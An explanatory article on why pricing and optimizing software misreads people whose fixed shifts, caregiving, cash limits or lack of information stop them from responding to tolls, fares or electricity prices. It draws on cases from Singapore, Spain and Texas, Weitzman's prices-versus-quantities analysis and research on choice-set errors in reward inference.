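# How optimizing systems misjudge people who cannot respond to incentives

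## What does it mean to respond to an incentive, and what stops people?

An incentive is a price, payment, reward or penalty that someone sets to change what other people do. A city charges drivers to enter its center at rush hour so some will travel later. A delivery company pays couriers more on a wet evening so more will come out. Managers and officials used to set most of these amounts a few times a year, but software now sets many of them, sometimes minute by minute.

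An optimizing system is a formula, a learned model or an AI agent that sets prices, pay, schedules or quotas to improve a measured outcome. A very simple toll formula might add fifty cents whenever traffic in an express lane slows below a set speed. A learned pay model uses thousands of past offers to estimate how likely a courier is to accept a job at each rate, then picks a rate. An AI agent may control much more. For example, a manager might ask it to cut overtime by a tenth and leave it to rewrite the roster, message the staff and decide who gets a bonus.

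What counts as a better outcome depends on who owns the system. A private toll operator usually wants revenue. A transit agency may want to move one in ten passengers out of the peak hour, while a road authority may want to keep traffic at a certain speed. A charge designed for the public good would be set to improve welfare, meaning everyone's gains minus everyone's losses. Each of these aims requires estimating how people will react when the price changes.

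### Elasticity

Economists express that reaction as an elasticity, the percentage change in what people do divided by the percentage change in a price or wage:

$$\text{elasticity} = \frac{\%\ \text{change in quantity}}{\%\ \text{change in price}}$$

If the price of a bridge crossing rises 10% and crossings fall 2%, the elasticity is −2/10, or −0.2. It is negative because people normally use less of something when its price rises. The elasticity for pay is usually positive. Behavior is inelastic when it changes little or not at all in response to the incentive.

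An elasticity is normally an average over a group. If the price of driving rises 10%, an elasticity of −0.2 could mean that every driver makes 2% fewer trips, or that one driver in ten gives up a fifth of their trips while the other nine drive as before and pay more. Someone who cares only about total traffic can ignore the difference.

For a system that aims to maximize revenue, elasticity determines the price. In *E-ZTax*, a study of American tolls, Finkelstein (2009) considers a government that wants only to raise money from drivers whose elasticity is constant. The best toll, as a share of the full price of the trip, equals 1 divided by the elasticity (ignoring the minus sign). At an elasticity of −4, the toll should be a quarter of the full price, and at −2 it should be half. If the elasticity is smaller in size than 1, the formula has no solution, because every increase in the toll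 raises revenue.

### A cleaner who has to drive

A hospital cleaner is due on the ward at 7:00. No bus runs early enough, so she drives. If the city puts a toll on the road, she pays it and drives at the same hour, so her elasticity is zero.

The cleaner is invented, but people in similar positions are easy to find. Newshub's *Auckland City Hospital's lowest-paid staff driving to work early, sleeping in cars* (2021) reported on New Zealand hospital workers with 6:30 shifts who got up before 4:00 to secure a parking space by 5:00. Some brought a duvet so they could sleep in the car until work began, and one cleaner carpooled with four colleagues. The Auckland case complicates the example a little, because a fixed shift rules out arriving late but not arriving very early. If the toll began at 6:00, the invented cleaner might well arrive at 5:50 and doze in the car park, and a traffic counter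 would record one fewer car during the toll period, which would look like a success.

The cleaner's choice set, the options she can actually take, contains only driving and losing the shift. A route planner would also list a bus, a train or a later departure, and a model built on that list would count these as options she had rejected. A constraint removes an option, while a taste only makes it unattractive. A rough test is whether more money would change the outcome. Someone who dislikes buses will ride one for enough money, but the cleaner can't take a bus that doesn't run, however large the discount.

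### Four reasons for not responding

In June 2013 Singapore's Land Transport Authority made metro rides free for passengers who exited a city-center station before 7:45 in the morning. The transport minister had hoped that 10% to 20% of commuters would shift out of the 8:00 to 9:00 peak. Yong (2014) reported in *The Straits Times* that about 7% did. Because the early fare had fallen by 100%, a crude estimate of the elasticity of peak travel with respect to that fare is about 0.07.

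Many of the commuters who kept traveling at peak hours could not switch. The authority polled 4,000 commuters, and two-thirds of the peak-hour travelers said they traveled then because they had no flexible work arrangement. That share may be somewhat high, since fixed hours are an easy answer to give a pollster. But a survey of 100 employers also found that half offered no flexible arrangements, according to a 2013 news report carried by hospitality.pro.

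Others could have moved but strongly preferred not to. Adrian Lim, writing in *My Paper* two days after Yong, quoted a 24-year-old auditor who valued the extra sleep and whose profession involves late nights anyway. Lim also spoke to a public relations executive who worried about looking like a poor team player if she or he left at 5:00 while everyone else was still working. The executive's case is harder to classify because the early start was formally available, but whether the executive could really choose it depends on how the boss would have reacted to someone leaving at 5:00.

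Habit is another reason people don't respond to incentives. In February 2014 a strike on the London Underground shut 171 of 270 stations for at least part of two days. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) tracked individual travel cards before, during and after the strike. When the stations reopened, some commuters kept the route they had found during the strike, although they could have taken it earlier. The effect was stronger where the Tube map distorts distances more, so some of what looks like habit was probably ignorance of a better route.

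Some people do not know the price. Finkelstein found that drivers who paid by electronic tag were much less aware of what they paid than drivers who used cash, even among regular commuters. Driving also became less responsive to tolls after toll roads adopted the tags. Across 123 toll facilities, Finkelstein estimated that tolls were 20% to 40% higher than they would have been with cash collection alone.

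### Why the four look alike in the data

Suppose four Singapore commuters leave the same station at 8:25, both before and after early rides become free. One has a fixed start time, one prefers to sleep later, one has never thought about travelling earlier and one hasn't heard of the offer. A fare-card record like the one Larcom and colleagues used contains only a card number, the entry and exit stations and the two times, so the four commuters' records match. They don't show whether a commuter rejected the earlier train or could never have caught it, and another year of data would only add more matching records. Econometricians have tried since the 1970s to separate unseen choice sets from preferences. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) notes that they have typically had to restrict the choice sets, the preferences or the kind of data to do so.

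This matters because the four need different things. A large enough reward would persuade the sleeper to change. An advertisement might be enough for the commuter who has not heard of the offer. Some disruption or a free trial might be enough for the one who travels by habit. The commuter with a fixed start time needs a different employer or a change in the current employer's rules.

A fact from outside the log can help. In *Estimating Rail Commuter Preferences under Endogenous Crowding*, Fujishima and Matsumoto (2026) studied a packed commuter line into central Tokyo using a 2015 survey that recorded when people started work. They worked out each commuter's desired arrival time mainly from the work start time, with an assumed safety margin, instead of guessing it from the train the commuter took. They could then estimate schedule inflexibility, which is how bad it is for a person to arrive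 earlier or later than planned. Each minute early was as bad as 0.39 extra minutes on the train, and each minute late was as bad as 0.49. Crowding at a rate of 100% added the equivalent of only 0.04 minutes to each minute of travel.

By those figures, arriving twenty minutes too early is as bad for a commuter as about 8 extra minutes of travel, while riding for forty minutes at 100% crowding is as bad as less than 2. Choosing the crowded train therefore doesn't show that people like crowds. The crowding figure is uncertain (it fell to zero under some assumptions about desired arrival times), but the burden of arriving at the wrong time remained large by comparison when the researchers let desired arrival times vary between commuters. Fujishima and Matsumoto also point out that a fare discount doesn't change when commuters want to arrive, whereas flexible hours may make their desired arrival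 times less strict.

### Short run and long run

People can respond more to an incentive when they have time to adjust. Deryugina, MacKay and Reif (2020), in *The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand*, studied more than 250 Illinois communities where electricity prices had changed sharply and stayed changed. The elasticity of household demand was −0.09 in the first six months and −0.27 two years later. A household can switch off lights right away, but it needs time to replace the refrigerator or the heating. A system that measures the effect of an incentive after a month may therefore greatly underestimate how much people will eventually respond.

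The response does not always grow over time, though. Singapore's free rides had moved about 7% of commuters in 2014, and the minister Josephine Teo gave the same figure two years later in *Speech by Mrs Josephine Teo* (2016). When the government tried free off-peak rides again, on the crowded North East Line, the Land Transport Authority's *8% of NEL Commuters Shift Out of Morning Peak* (2026) put the shift at nearly 8% after about six weeks. By then officials had stopped hoping for 20%. The Ministry of Transport's *Clarifications on Free Morning Off-Peak Rail Rides Scheme on NEL* (2025) described the target as a small proportion of commuters "able and willing" to move, and used the earlier 7% as its benchmark. The forecast was sensible, and the modest shift still relieved the busiest stretch of the line by as much as two extra trains would have.

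A larger long-run response also doesn't mean that people were free to change their behavior all along. *Data-Driven Mixed-Methods Framework for Cybernetic Urban Mobility Governance* (2025), a study of commuting to a university campus, collected comments about switching from the car to public transit. Many people said it doubled or tripled their journey. Some were thinking of changing jobs, and some expected to retire early. If they do, their car trips will disappear from the traffic data, and demand will look elastic.

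### Kinds of constraint

Fixed shifts are probably the most familiar obstacle. KVIA reported that in the American Job Quality Study, a national survey, about 41% of workers said they had little or no control over how many hours they worked, on which days, or when they could take time off. Caring for others also ties people to someone else's timetable. The campus study mentions parents who could give an early lecture only by dropping their children off before the kindergarten opened.

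Physical limits can also stop people from responding to an incentive. A bonus for punctuality doesn't lengthen the time a bus driver can go without a toilet, and the British union Unite says drivers regularly work five and a half hours before they can take a break from driving, according to Personnel Today.

Lack of cash removes options that look cheap on a yearly view. Streetsblog SF's *Late night workers could save big with 24 hour transit* (2019) cited an estimate that running a car would take 31% of a late-shift worker's income, or 42% with a lease. Better night pay at a warehouse across town is no use to a person who cannot afford the car to get there. Singapore's off-peak pass cost S$80 a month against S$120 for the ordinary one, as IPS Commons' *Shifting travel demand* noted, but the buyer had to commit the S$80 up front. (Need can also push the other way and make people very responsive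 to pay, as with a courier who has rent due on Friday.)

Sometimes there is no alternative route. The outer part of the North East Line will not connect to any other railway until a new line opens around 2030, and ten express bus services can together carry only about one trainload, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Transcript of Acting Minister Jeffrey Siow's Media Doorstop Interview* (2025). Legal rules can also remove an option. European Union law generally limits a truck driver to nine hours of driving a day, or ten hours twice a week, and a driver who has reached the limit cannot lawfully take another load, however much it pays.

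### Who can lift a constraint

Most of these limits are fixed only for the person who lives with them, and someone else could change them. Teo's speech describes a logistics firm, Santa Fe, where staff used to wait for someone to unlock the office by hand at 8:00. The firm installed a card reader on the door, which let employees start and finish earlier regardless of fares. The Singapore government did something similar as an employer. Under its staggered hours, some 14,000 officers near the free-ride stations could choose to start before 7:45, according to the Public Service Division's *Public sector agencies support free rail travel into city area before 0745h*. The hospital could start the cleaner's shift at 7:30, or the city could run a bus at 6:15. Charging her a toll puts no pressure on either of them, unless so many cleaners quit that the hospital notices.

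An optimizing system that sees only prices and actions can make two errors about a person who cannot respond to an incentive. The first is to expect a response that will not come. Suppose the system takes an average elasticity of −0.2, raises a toll by half and predicts 10% fewer crossings by hospital staff on the early shift. Their crossings do not fall, and if the target is a quantity, the obvious next step is to raise the toll again. Discounts have the same weakness. When a member of parliament asked for cheaper early rides, the Ministry of Transport's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Review Quantum of Rebates* (2023) answered that later passengers would have to make up the lost revenue, including those who cannot change their work hours.

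The other error is to treat the lack of response as a preference. The cleaner drove when the toll was $5 and again when it was $8, so the model infers that driving at that hour is worth over $8 more to her than any other option on its list, including the bus. Her behavior shows only that paying $8 was better than losing the shift. A planner who trusts the inference could conclude that early-shift staff like their cars and that nobody would ride a 6:15 bus.

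## What does it cost to assume a response that is not there?

Suppose 1,000 cars use the road to the cleaner's hospital in the peak hour, and each does $5 of harm to other people by slowing them down and polluting the air. The city wants to cut the number to 800 and lets software set the toll. The software's demand model treats all drivers alike and predicts that each $1 of toll will remove 40 cars, so the toll starts at $5.

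The toll is worthwhile if that prediction is right. Two hundred cars leave, which spares other people $1,000 of harm. The drivers who leave lose a trip at that hour that was worth between a few cents and nearly $5 more to them than their next best option. The average loss is $2.50, or $500 in total, so the city expects a net gain of $500 a day.

But 600 of the drivers have fixed shifts and no other way to get to work. The other 400 can change their plans, and 16 of them leave the road for each $1 of toll. The $5 toll therefore removes 80 cars, avoids $400 of harm and costs the drivers who leave $200. The city's net gain is $200, which is less than it expected but better than no toll.

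The damage comes from insisting on the target. Reducing traffic to 800 cars requires a $12.50 toll. The lost trips are then worth an average of $6.25 each, or $1,250 in total, and the city ends up $250 a day worse off than with no toll.

| | Predicted at $5 | Actual at $5 | Actual at $12.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars that leave | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| Harm avoided | $1,000 | $400 | $1,000 |
| Value of lost trips | $500 | $200 | $1,250 |
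| Net gain per day | $500 | $200 | −$250 |
| Tolls paid by the 600 fixed drivers | not in the model | $3,000 | $7,500 |

The toll can climb to $12.50 if no one corrects the model. At $5, the road sensors count 920 cars, 120 more than the target of 800. The model assumes that each extra dollar removes 40 cars, so it raises the toll by $3. At $8 there are still 872 cars, so the toll goes to $9.80 and then to $10.88. Each increase closes 40% of the remaining gap. The net gain falls to zero at $10 and is negative above that, but the program appears to be working because traffic keeps moving toward 800.

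No toll reaches a target below 600. At $25 all the flexible drivers have gone, and a higher toll only takes more money from the rest, unless it gets so high that they give up their jobs.

### Why the $5 toll was right anyway

The demand model was badly wrong, yet $5 was the best toll the city could have set. If each dollar of toll removes *s* cars, a toll of *t* dollars produces

$$\text{net gain} = 5st - \frac{st^2}{2}$$

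The first term is the harm avoided. The second is the value of the lost trips, since *st* drivers leave and each loses *t*/2 on average. The gain is largest at *t* = 5, whatever the value of *s*. A city can therefore charge drivers $5 for the harm they do and let each decide whether the trip is worth it, without knowing how many will still drive.

The target of 800 cars depended on the elasticity and was right only if 40 drivers would leave for each dollar. At 16 per dollar, the right number was 920, so the software's later corrections were unnecessary.

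A revenue goal has the same weakness. In the software's model, revenue peaks at $6,250 a day with a toll of $12.50. That toll actually brings in $10,000 a day, and higher tolls bring in more as long as the 600 unresponsive drivers keep driving. A private operator that noticed this could charge them more on purpose.

The result for the $5 toll holds only when the harm per car is constant, which is a fair approximation for fumes but a poor one for congestion. Suppose the harm done by one more car falls by a cent for each car that leaves. The best toll is then about $3.57 if 40 cars leave per dollar and $4.31 if 16 do. It is higher when fewer people can respond because more cars stay on the road and each one causes more delay. The city therefore needs an elasticity here, though a large mistake about it changes the toll by only 74 cents.

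### Payments that efficiency measures leave out

At $12.50 the fixed drivers pay $7,500 a day, but none of that money is part of the $250 loss. The loss comes from flexible drivers. Between $5 and $12.50, 120 of them give up trips that were worth $8.75 on average and did $5 of harm each, which wastes $450. The first $5 gained $200, so the net loss is $250.

That $450 is a deadweight loss, value lost because people give up something worth more to them than it costs others. The cleaner's $12.50 toll is a transfer to the city budget. She drives as before, and the sum of everyone's gains and losses stays the same. If all 1,000 drivers had fixed shifts, the deadweight loss would be zero whether the toll was $5 or $50. A city that judged its tolls only by deadweight loss would therefore rate them best where people had the least choice.

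Calling a transfer neutral means counting a dollar the same whoever pays it. Many economists instead give more weight to a dollar that comes from a poorer person. One simple rule makes the weight inversely proportional to income, so that a dollar counts double for someone who earns half as much. Let a dollar count as 1 for everyone in the example except the fixed drivers, for whom it counts as *w*. The $5 toll then produces

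$$\text{weighted net gain} = 200 - 3{,}000\,(w - 1)$$

The $200 gain falls to zero when *w* is about 1.07. Under the simple rule, the toll does more harm than good if the fixed drivers earn just 6% less than the people who benefit from the revenue. If they earn half as much, the gain becomes a loss of $2,800.

Returning the toll revenue to drivers changes the conclusion again. The $5 toll raises $4,600 a day, enough to give each of the 1,000 original drivers $4.60. As long as people get the payment whether or not they drive, the toll discourages driving as much as before. A fixed driver then loses 40 cents a day instead of $5, and *w* would have to reach 1.83 to wipe out the gain. If the harm is all delay on that road, the 920 remaining drivers also each save about 43 cents' worth of time, which roughly offsets the 40-cent loss.

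A refund works less well when the charge is $12.50. Each driver gets $10 back, so the fixed drivers lose only $2.50, but no refund restores the trips that people should have kept making. It also matters who receives the refund. If the city shared the $4,600 among 10,000 residents, the cleaner would get 46 cents.

### Setting a price or setting a quantity

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked when a planner should name a price and when a quantity. With full knowledge it makes no difference, because for every quantity there is a price that produces it. The choice matters when the planner is unsure how costly it will be for people to comply and cannot revise the order quickly. Weitzman's measure of the advantage of prices over quantities is

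$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''^2}\,(B'' + C'')$$

For the toll, the quantity is the number of cars removed. C″ is how fast the cost of removing one more car rises. B″ is how fast the benefit of removing one more car changes, so it is zero when harm per car is constant and negative when each further removal does less good. σ² is the average squared error in the planner's estimate of the cost of removing the last car. Prices do better when Δ is positive.

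The city's mistake fits this formula exactly. At 200 departures, the last lost trip was worth $5 in the software's model but $12.50 in reality, an error of $7.50. B″ is zero, and C″ is 1/16 because each further departure costs a sixteenth of a dollar more than the one before. With 7.5² in place of σ², the formula gives $450, the difference between gaining $200 with a $5 toll and losing $250 with an 800-car target.

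Setting a quantity works better than setting a price when missing the target would do great harm. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to fly would waste money, since some could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price and getting too few planes would be a disaster. Similarly, if a bridge can safely hold 800 cars, a $5 toll that left 920 on it would be a terrible policy. Weitzman also shows that a planner's uncertainty about how strongly people will respond to a price strengthens the case for quantities whenever the benefit function is curved.

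The formula gives less guidance when people can hardly respond at all. C″ is then very large and Δ is close to zero, because either instrument leads to nearly the same result. Weitzman concludes that "non-economic" factors should decide such cases, and these presumably include who ends up paying.

Quantity rules can also be harder on constrained people than tolls are. Suppose the city bans each car one weekday in five. Traffic falls to 800, but on any day 120 of the banned cars belong to people who need to get to a shift. If a missed shift costs $100, together they lose $12,000 a day. That money goes to nobody else, unlike the $7,500 in tolls. Weitzman points out more generally that a price sorts people by how much it costs them to comply, which a uniform order cannot do.

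Tradable permits combine a limit with a price. The city could give each driver four permits a week and let drivers trade them. There would be 800 cars a day, and permits would trade at $12.50. The cleaner would buy one extra permit a week, or $2.50 a day, the same as under the $12.50 toll with a full refund. The city would still lose $250 a day because the limit is too tight, but it could tell this from the permit price, since permits would sell for $12.50 when a car does $5 of harm.

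*Tolls vs tradable permits for managing travel on a bimodal congested network* (Lindsey, de Palma and Rezaeinia, 2022) compares two ways for a city to control driving into its center. In the paper's model, demand, road capacity and transit vary from day to day, and the city has to fix either the toll or the number of permits in advance. The fixed toll does better in most of the numerical examples, often by a significant margin. Part of the reason is that when travelers have the same preferences, the best toll stays the same if more people travel or if an accident narrows the road into the center, while the best number of permits usually changes.

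This ranking depends on the model. Lindsey and colleagues describe an earlier model in which permits did better in most cases, though only slightly on average, and another in which permits did better when roads clogged easily and demand was high and erratic. Their own model gives every traveler the option of transit, so it compares the instruments for people who have a choice. Even so, suburban travelers, who could bypass the center, fared better under both instruments than travelers who had to go downtown.

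They also note that giving everyone equal permits would tend to help poorer households, who drive less on average and could sell the permits they did not use. A low-paid worker who has to drive every day would be an exception.

### Prices or rationing when people need different amounts

Weitzman returned to the subject three years later with a different concern. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, considered goods such as basic food, shelter and medical care, where a society may care who gets the good and not only about total value. Supporters of prices say that people who need more will pay more. Supporters of rationing reply that people with more money will pay more too. The paper puts both arguments into one formula for the advantage of a price over equal rations:

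$$\delta = V[\varepsilon] - B^2\hat{p}^2\,V[\lambda]$$

V[ε] is the variance in need, measured by how much people with the same income differ in what they would buy. V[λ] is the variance in how much an extra dollar matters to people, which grows with income inequality. The remaining term, B times the market price, is the average demand that the price must eliminate. Prices are better at reaching those in need when needs differ a lot, and rations are better when incomes differ a lot.

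The size of the shortage can determine whether a price or rationing does better. Suppose households would use an average of 30 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day if it were free, their needs have a variance of 9, and the value of a dollar has a variance of 0.25. If there are 26 kilowatt-hours per household, the price has to cut average use by 4, and δ is 9 − 16 × 0.25 = 5, so a price does better. If supply drops to 20, the price has to cut average use by 10, and δ is 9 − 100 × 0.25 = −16, so rationing does better even though needs and incomes are the same.

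The model treats need and income as unrelated, which is doubtful if low-paid jobs like the cleaner's tend to have the strictest hours. It also ignores who gets the revenue, which Weitzman warns might be the most relevant consideration of all, since the money could help flood victims or go to an oil billionaire. If people can resell their rations, both buyer and seller gain, but the good may no longer reach those who need it most.

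### Spain's hourly electricity price

Electricity is a good place to test these ideas because suppliers can change its price every hour and meters record how much each household uses. Power systems have traditionally kept spare plants for the few hours when demand is highest. A country can build fewer of these plants if households cut back when prices rise, but it may run short of power if planners count on a response that doesn't come.

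In October 2015 Spain made hourly electricity pricing the default for households. The price followed the wholesale market, and the grid operator published the next day's prices each evening. In *Estimating the Elasticity to Real-Time Pricing*, Fabra, Rapson and colleagues (2021) analyzed hourly meter readings from two utilities for a random sample of about 21,000 homes, covering January 2016 to June 2017.

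They used forecasts of the next day's wind power to measure how households responded to price, because high demand itself pushes prices up and would distort a simple comparison of expensive and cheap hours. A windy forecast lowers the price across Spain but gives a family no other reason to run the washing machine, so any change in electricity use that follows the forecast should be a response to price. As a check, they ran the same analysis on households that paid a flat rate and had no price changes to respond to.

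The average elasticity was zero. In one version of the analysis, the estimate was −0.014 for households on hourly prices and −0.011 for those on flat rates, so hourly pricing accounted for little of the small negative estimate.

Constraints were probably not the main reason households did not respond to the hourly tariff. A survey by the Spanish regulator found that 77% of households did not know how it differed from the alternatives. One of the utilities offered an app with price information, but only 9% of its customers in the data used it, typically once every 16 weeks. Households also had little to gain. The highest price of the day was on average only 23% above the lowest, and even a household that moved all its consumption to the cheapest hour of each day would have saved only €1.91 a month. Moving a tenth of it would have saved 19 cents, so many people who ignored the tariff were making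 sensible use of their time.

Spanish households responded when the incentive changed, so a planner who had taken the earlier finding of no response as proof that they could not shift their electricity use would have been wrong. In June 2021 Spain introduced fixed daily bands for network charges, with a high rate at peak hours on weekdays and a very low one at night and on weekends. In *Measuring the impact of time-of-use pricing on electricity consumption*, Enrich, Li and colleagues compared Spanish consumption before and after the change with consumption in Portugal, and estimated that the new charges cut peak use by up to 9%. People also used less at those hours on weekends, when the price was the same all day, which suggests they had formed a habit instead of checking the tariff.

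### Who gained and who lost in Spain

*When Do Consumers Lose from Variable Electricity Pricing?* (Engelman Lado, Chen and Amin, 2025) describes the effects of variable prices on low-income consumers as understudied. These effects are hard to study partly because meter data don't include income. Reguant, Fabra and Wang (2025) addressed this problem for 1.3 million Spanish households in *The Distributional Impacts of Time-Varying Electricity Pricing*. They sorted homes into types by when they used electricity and how much capacity they had contracted for, then calculated what mix of incomes each type must have for the totals to match the known incomes in each postal area.

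They used those estimates to calculate what each household would have paid under different tariffs if it had used the same electricity at the same times. This assumes that households would not have responded to the tariffs at all, which is reasonable for the hourly price, given the earlier result, but less safe for the daily bands, which did change behavior.

The hourly price barely changed the average bill of any income group. The poorest fifth of households paid €48.40 a month under both the hourly and the flat price, and the richest fifth paid €60.60. Richer households used more electricity at expensive times of day, but poorer households' heating offset this. Power cost more in winter, and 27% of the poorest fifth relied on electric heating, against 12% of the richest. Price bands that varied by time of day but stayed the same all year removed the winter effect and kept the time-of-day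 effect, so they saved the poorest fifth about 60 cents a month and cost the richest fifth about 90 cents.

The average also doesn't show how much bills vary from month to month. For the poorest fifth, the typical swing was 36% of the average bill under hourly prices, compared with 33% under a flat price and 30% under daily bands. A family with no savings may care more about a high bill in January than about the yearly total. The data lack December, so Reguant and colleagues may understate the burden on homes with electric heating. An earlier draft, *The Distributional Impacts of Real-Time Pricing* (Cahana, Fabra and colleagues, 2022), found the hourly price slightly worse for poorer households overall. Its simulations showed that these households were especially exposed to price shocks in winter.

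### What a smart thermostat can change

A thermostat that receives the next day's prices can warm a house before an expensive hour and let it cool slightly during that hour, so nobody has to check an app or get up at 3:00 in the morning. Fabra and colleagues list automation, along with awareness and easily available information, among the conditions that might make hourly prices work. They infer this from people's reasons for not responding, and did not compare homes with and without automatic controls. The experiments they cite found elasticities of −0.10 to −0.18 when households got advance warning of large price increases, so removing the need to monitor prices does seem to help.

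At a saving of 19 cents a month, a €100 thermostat would take about 44 years to pay for itself. Larger price differences would shorten that, and software can shift much more consumption in homes with electric cars and batteries. Cahana and colleagues warn that richer households are likely to buy such equipment first, which could leave poorer ones paying the high prices that others avoid.

Automation helps people who could change when they use electricity but don't know the price or don't bother to follow it. It does much less for a family with a plug-in radiator in a drafty flat, because the heat escapes before the expensive hour is over, and a thermostat that turns the heating off leaves them cold.

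### Texas households on wholesale prices

In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas raised the need for heat and knocked out power plants at the same time. To draw more electricity from generators, the state's utility commission set the wholesale price at $9,000 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average of $35. Most households had fixed rates, but a retailer called Griddy charged its customers wholesale prices plus a monthly fee of $9.99. Griddy charged about 29,000 customers $29 million for the storm, or roughly $1,000 each, according to The Texas Tribune's *Griddy Energy customers may be off the hook for exorbitant energy bills* (2021).

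Joshua Rhodes, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune (2021) that a Griddy customer might usually pay 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the storm price of $9 per kilowatt-hour, he said, a normal day's use would cost $290.

Some customers did respond. *As power has returned to Texas homes, residents face a new hurdle* (Yang and Malik, 2021) reports that David Astrein of Houston and his wife stopped using the dishwasher, washer and dryer and turned on as few lights as possible, but kept the heat on for their five-month-old son. Griddy charged them $2,738.66 for 20 days, compared with $129.85 for all of January. A demand model based only on their total consumption could easily miss their effort to cut back, because the cold was increasing their need for heat at the same time.

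The same was true across the state. *Assessing the Potential for Building Sector Retrofits to Mitigate ERCOT Electricity Shortfalls* (2024) reports that homes and businesses used 50% to 74% of the electricity delivered at the daily peak outside February, and as much as 83% during the storm.

Customers' only other option was to leave Griddy. The company urged them to do so before the worst prices hit, and Yang and Malik report that 20% had left by the Sunday. Astrein was not among them. According to CBS News, many other suppliers were unable to take new customers during the freeze, so customers who tried to heed the warning could still be stuck.

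The high price did not balance supply and demand, so the grid operator, ERCOT, had to order power cuts, a crude form of rationing. This was the kind of emergency in which Weitzman thought it "doesn't pay to 'fool around' with prices." Griddy's co-founder Gregory Craig blamed the regulators and said the model would have worked if the grid had not failed. His complaint has some merit, since an independent monitor found that ERCOT had kept the $9,000 price in place for 32 hours too long. But a tariff that works only when the grid is working exposes households to high prices when they have the fewest options.

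Griddy earned only $6.48 on Astrein's bill and passed the rest through to the wholesale market. In a standard efficiency calculation, whatever the family paid for heat above the cost of producing it was a transfer.

A later settlement waived unpaid charges for February 15 to 19, the days of the $9,000 price, according to CBS News' *Griddy Energy settles with Texas, releasing customers from $9,000 power bills*. The Texas Attorney General said customers who had already paid had to pursue a claim in bankruptcy court. Griddy took payments automatically, so these customers included people who had never agreed to a particular bill. Brenda Baskett of Rockwall told The Texas Tribune that Griddy had charged all but $700 of her $7,300 bill to her credit card before she could dispute it. Texas then banned retailers from exposing households directly to wholesale prices, according to *Optimal Mechanisms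 for Demand Response* (2024).

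## Why do the data mislead the system?

The toll software in the earlier example assumed that each dollar would remove 40 cars, when it removed only 16. Software usually estimates a number like that from records of what people did at past prices. To turn those records into values, economists and AI researchers commonly use a formula in which people are more likely to choose an option the more it is worth to them:

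$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta v(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta v(c')}}$$

C is the choice set, v(c) is the value of option c, and β is how reliably people pick the best option. Suppose β is 1, values are in dollars, and a person has two options. If the options are equally good, the person picks each half the time. If one is worth $2 more than the other, the person picks it 88% of the time. The denominator sums over every option in the choice set, so what a choice implies depends on what else the person could have done.

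### Twenty mornings at a $10 toll

Suppose the hospital cleaner drives at 7:00 on 20 days and pays a $10 toll each time. The software's model assumes she could have driven at 9:00 for free. Let v be how many dollars more the 7:00 trip is worth to her than the 9:00 trip, before the toll. On each day, the model gives her this chance of driving at 7:00:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v-10)}}$$

The chance of twenty 7:00 trips in a row is about one in a million if v is 10, 38% if it is 13, 87% if it is 15 and 99.9% if it is 20. A higher v always fits the record better, so no finite value fits best.

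Designers often set the software's range of plausible values in advance. If it starts out treating every value from $0 to $30 as equally likely, its average estimate after the 20 days is about $22. With a range of $0 to $60, the estimate is about $37, even though the cleaner did the same thing in both cases.

If 7:00 was her only option, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the chance is 1 whatever v is. Her trips then give no information about v, however many she makes. She might prefer to go at 9:00 even without a toll, which would make v negative.

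### When the list of options is wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines this error in robots that learn what people want by watching what they do. In one example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never notices the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

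If a person does something that isn't on the robot's list of options, the list is obviously wrong. Freedman and colleagues therefore looked at errors that are harder to catch, where the person's choice is on the list but the list doesn't match her real options. They tested these errors in four gridworlds, simulated boards of 20 by 20 squares with a goal worth 2 points in one corner and patches of lava on the way. The robot saw a single route that the simulated person had picked as the best of her options, and had to work out from it how much she cared about avoiding lava and finishing quickly.

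The robot made this inference once with the person's true options and once with a wrong list. Regret is the number of points the robot lost by acting on the second inference instead of the first. Each row of the table averages 24 trials, and "best option" means the best one on either list.

| Error in the robot's list | Could the person take the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out options she has | Yes | 0.04 |
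| Includes options she lacks | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Includes options she lacks | No | 0.228 |
| Both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list often didn't change what the robot did. A few very bad trials raised the average in the last row, including one with a regret of 24.7 points.

The first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. When a short list and a long list both contain the best option, the person picks that option whichever list she actually has, so the robot sees the same choice. If the robot loses a point by mistaking the short list for the long one, it must gain a point by mistaking the long one for the short one. When the two mistakes are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

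That balance isn't guaranteed in a toll system. A route planner lists buses and departure times that are available to somebody, so it probably includes options a given person lacks more often than it omits options she has. The proof also requires that the person could take the best option, and the cleaner can't if she would rather go at 9:00.

In the worst case, the robot learned the opposite of the truth. One simulated person had only two routes, both terrible, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of her options left out the other terrible route and included several that were shorter and safer. Her choice was the longest route on that list and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that she liked lava and long journeys.

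The same thing could happen with a toll. Suppose the cleaner can drive at 7:00 for $10, or arrive at 5:00 before the toll starts and sleep in her car. The model lists only the 7:00 trip and a free one at 9:00. She drives at 7:00, so the model could infer that she likes early starts and doesn't mind tolls. If the list had included 5:00, her choice would also have shown that she will pay to sleep longer.

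A list that includes everything the person can do usually prevents this reversal, because it also contains the worse options she turned down. It doesn't prevent it for someone with only one option, since she turned nothing down. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving robots long lists to make the worst error less likely. A long list would help with the missing 5:00 trip, but it wouldn't remove the imaginary 9:00 one.

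These are early theoretical results from toy environments. The researchers drew most of the lists at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, so the figures don't show how often each error occurs in practice. They also tested a more human limitation in a fifth gridworld, where the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. She overlooked a single route that avoided the lava, and the robot's regret was 0.666.

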